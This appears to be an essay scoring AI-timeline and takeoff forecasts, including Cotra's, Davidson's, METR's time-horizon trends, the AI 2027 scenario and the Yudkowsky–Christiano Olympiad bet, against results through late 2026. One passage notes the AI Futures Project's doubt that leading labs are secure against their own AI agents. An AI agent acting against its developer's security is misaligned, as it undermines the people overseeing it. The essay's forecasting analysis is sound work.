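Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, then extended the growth of computing power to the date when machines would match it. Kurzweil used much the same method, as did Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Computing power did keep growing exponentially, but the step from computing power to ability was weak. Moravec's second date is 30 years later than his first. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that is 20 doublings, which corresponds to a millionfold change in how much power human-level AI would need. The method can produce almost any date this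 century because that estimate can vary so much.

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast used a more relevant quantity, the effective compute needed to train a brain-like system rather than the computing power needed to run one. Her median was 2050, about twenty years later than the cruder forecasts, and currently looks worse. Human-level AI in 2029 would not refute her forecast, because she put half the probability on dates before 2050, but a forecaster who had put more weight on the late 2020s would deserve a better score.

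Davidson's model started from a similar estimate of the compute required and added AI's help with research. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than he expected. The faster growth alone could explain most of the change in his forecast date. Growth of tenfold every two years multiplies effective compute by about 300 million from 2023 to 2040. At the thirteenfold annual growth implied by the 2024 estimates, the same increase takes less than eight years, ending around 2031.

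This is the clearest example of an error in a model's inputs. It doesn't show that the equations were right, since anyone who updated the inputs already knew how quickly AI had improved.

### Time horizons

In August 2025, a forecaster could have extended GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at either of two measured rates. Fifteen months later, according to Faisal, the best models could complete work that takes a person about a 40-hour work week.

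| Doubling time extended from August 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 | When the forecast reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (METR's long-run trend) | 11 hours | December 2027 |
| 135 days (the rate during 2025) | 26 hours | February 2027 |

Growth stayed roughly exponential, but the long-run rate was much too slow. The recent rate was only about three months behind.

Some observers at the time found progress disappointing. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, reported GPT-5's results, including an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. One commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was far below that curve but ahead of METR's long-run trend.

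In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The old trend gave just under 20 hours, and she raised that figure because recent progress might have been faster. In March, she judged the forecast much too conservative after Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 METR software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

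The November result is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. At METR's latest doubling time, a 40-hour horizon would grow to only about 50 hours by the end of December, so her correction may have been too large. The comparison isn't exact, because METR's newer tasks are more open-ended than the ones she was forecasting.

An AI's time horizon can depend more on the type of task than on a year of progress. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas were about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be about four times longer. He also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

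The recent growth rate isn't always the safer one to extrapolate. In late 2025 the leading AI company had annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing roughly fourfold a year. At that pace its revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. By mid-2026, as Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Anthropic's revenue had been growing at an annualised 8,400% for five and a half months, which would take it to the size of the whole world economy in early 2028. These two extrapolations, made about six months apart, differ by nearly four years.

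### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) included many numerical predictions with dates, which anyone could check. In February 2026, two of its co-authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
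| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, compared with the published graph | 1 | 0.66 times the pace |
| 80% time horizon, compared with a typical run of the model | 1 | 1.04 times the pace |

The two results for time horizons differ because the published graph contained an error. The forecasters' model had been almost exactly right so far, but most readers had seen only the graph.

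The SWE-bench forecast was the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts. The best score had been 72%, and it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress on SWE-bench, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that overall progress has been about 65% of the scenario's pace, giving equal weight to each category of prediction. Weighting each individual prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With more data, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% in August 2026.

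The scenario's description of events by mid-2026 was less accurate. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government had merged the country's main AI projects by then, which hasn't happened. The leading American company in the scenario was also secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that standard, since neither is secure against its own AI agents. The scenario's estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months.

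The authors were assessing their own work. Naam, an outsider using different data, was much more critical. He found that the 80% horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as Google's. Impossible requests and experienced staff probably exaggerate this gap, as they do in his comparison with METR's trend, but even allowing for that, the scenario would still look too fast on everyday research tasks.

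A single figure for the pace of progress also hides differences that matter for takeoff. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic as much as *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. By that calculation, reality was ahead of the scenario on the speedup from AI, which drives the feedback loop, even though it was behind on most other measures.

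### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
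| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

*The 2070 is a later reading of Kokotajlo's 30% chance by 2040. The April 2026 dates apply the reported shift of about a year and a half.*

Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved by about two and a half years when several newspapers reported in early 2026 that he had greatly postponed his forecast. They had compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with later medians or with the output of a model that used Lifland's settings. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, so comparing an old most likely year with a new median overstates the delay.

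The December 2025 revision was mainly structural, because in the new model AI speeds up research less before full automation.

The April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), mostly changed the inputs. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that he thought an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one. With a steady four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. METR's data supported the faster doubling time, but the lower horizon requirement was based on Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

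In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest single reason.

The December 2025 change was reasonable at the time, since AI was speeding up research less than *AI 2027* had assumed, but it looks worse in hindsight. Less than a year later, METR's assessment implied a speed-up that was very unlikely under the revised model and didn't occur until 2027 even in the original scenario. The scenario was too fast at first and then too slow. Making AI's contribution larger or smaller throughout can't correct both errors, because the contribution grew more steeply than in either version. The second error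 is smaller if extra compute caused much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano reported that he put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Their early discussion had left the deadline unclear. In a comment quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked to settle the bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold.

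In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said it worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

The result doubles Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's (one bit of evidence), because Yudkowsky had given twice the probability to an AI winning gold. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. He was right, since OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and failed on the last, but correctly predicting that an unlikely event won't happen adds very little to a forecaster's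 credibility.

Christiano had said in advance that an AI gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on smooth growth in model size. But he warned that the bet was weak evidence about trend extrapolation, since AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, and about continuity in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving. A commenter guessed that most people in deep learning would have put the chance of a gold above 16%, so the result supports ordinary opinion in the field as much as Yudkowsky's theory.

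### Inputs and structure

Most of the recent errors were on the slow side, including those in METR's long-run trend, Cotra's January forecast, Greenblatt's expectations and Davidson's inputs. *AI 2027* is the main exception.

Extrapolating from recent data has worked well over a year or so, but extrapolating from a long average that included a slower period has worked badly. The errors so far have mostly been in the rate of growth. Growth has stayed exponential, although a series of faster and faster exponentials is hard to distinguish from a single curve that grows faster than exponentially.

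The feedback-loop models have a weaker record on dates, largely because of inputs taken from trends. When modellers replace those inputs, the predicted dates move close to those from simple extrapolation. The record therefore gives little reason to prefer either method for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The models are distinctive in predicting that AI speeds up research well before it can do all of the work itself. METR's assessment supports that prediction, but no version of the AI Futures Project's forecasts got the timing right.

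### A small and selective record

These forecasters are far from independent. Most of the recent forecasts rely on METR's time horizons, so one new measurement can change them all. Kokotajlo postponed his median in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, and again that August after a conversation with Greenblatt. In 2024, Lifland moved his own median earlier, which he thinks was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. When several of them revise in the same direction, their revisions may amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

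Forecasters may also react late to the same evidence. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions corrected earlier failures to respond to what AI companies had already reported. In early 2026, Wiblin prepared a video about why experts were expecting AGI later than before, but opinion had reversed by the time he released it.

People also remember successful forecasts more than failed ones, which is partly why Kurzweil and Legg look prescient. One failure was the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. If twenty forecasters had picked dates five years apart through the century, one would be within two and a half years of the right answer by luck alone.

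### Timelines and takeoff

Nearly all of these scores concern when AI reaches some level of ability. Takeoff speed depends on the interval between two levels, and a forecaster can get a date right and the interval wrong, or the reverse. Suppose one forecaster expects automated coding in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028, while another expects them in 2032 and 2033. If AI automates coding in 2027, the first forecaster has the better timeline, but both predicted a one-year gap, and that prediction would still be untested.

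No takeoff forecast can be checked against outcomes yet. *AI 2027* places the whole period from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. Christiano's test requires world output to double, and output is still growing by only about 3% a year. The three years in Davidson's forecast begin when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and forecasters have not agreed on how to measure when that happens.

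Modellers are therefore revising their takeoff forecasts without results to check them against. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model so that developers must train a new system before they can benefit from better software, which lowered the model's probability of a very fast takeoff. The change is sensible but untested. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of any takeoff forecast, but it covers a period when people were still directing the research.
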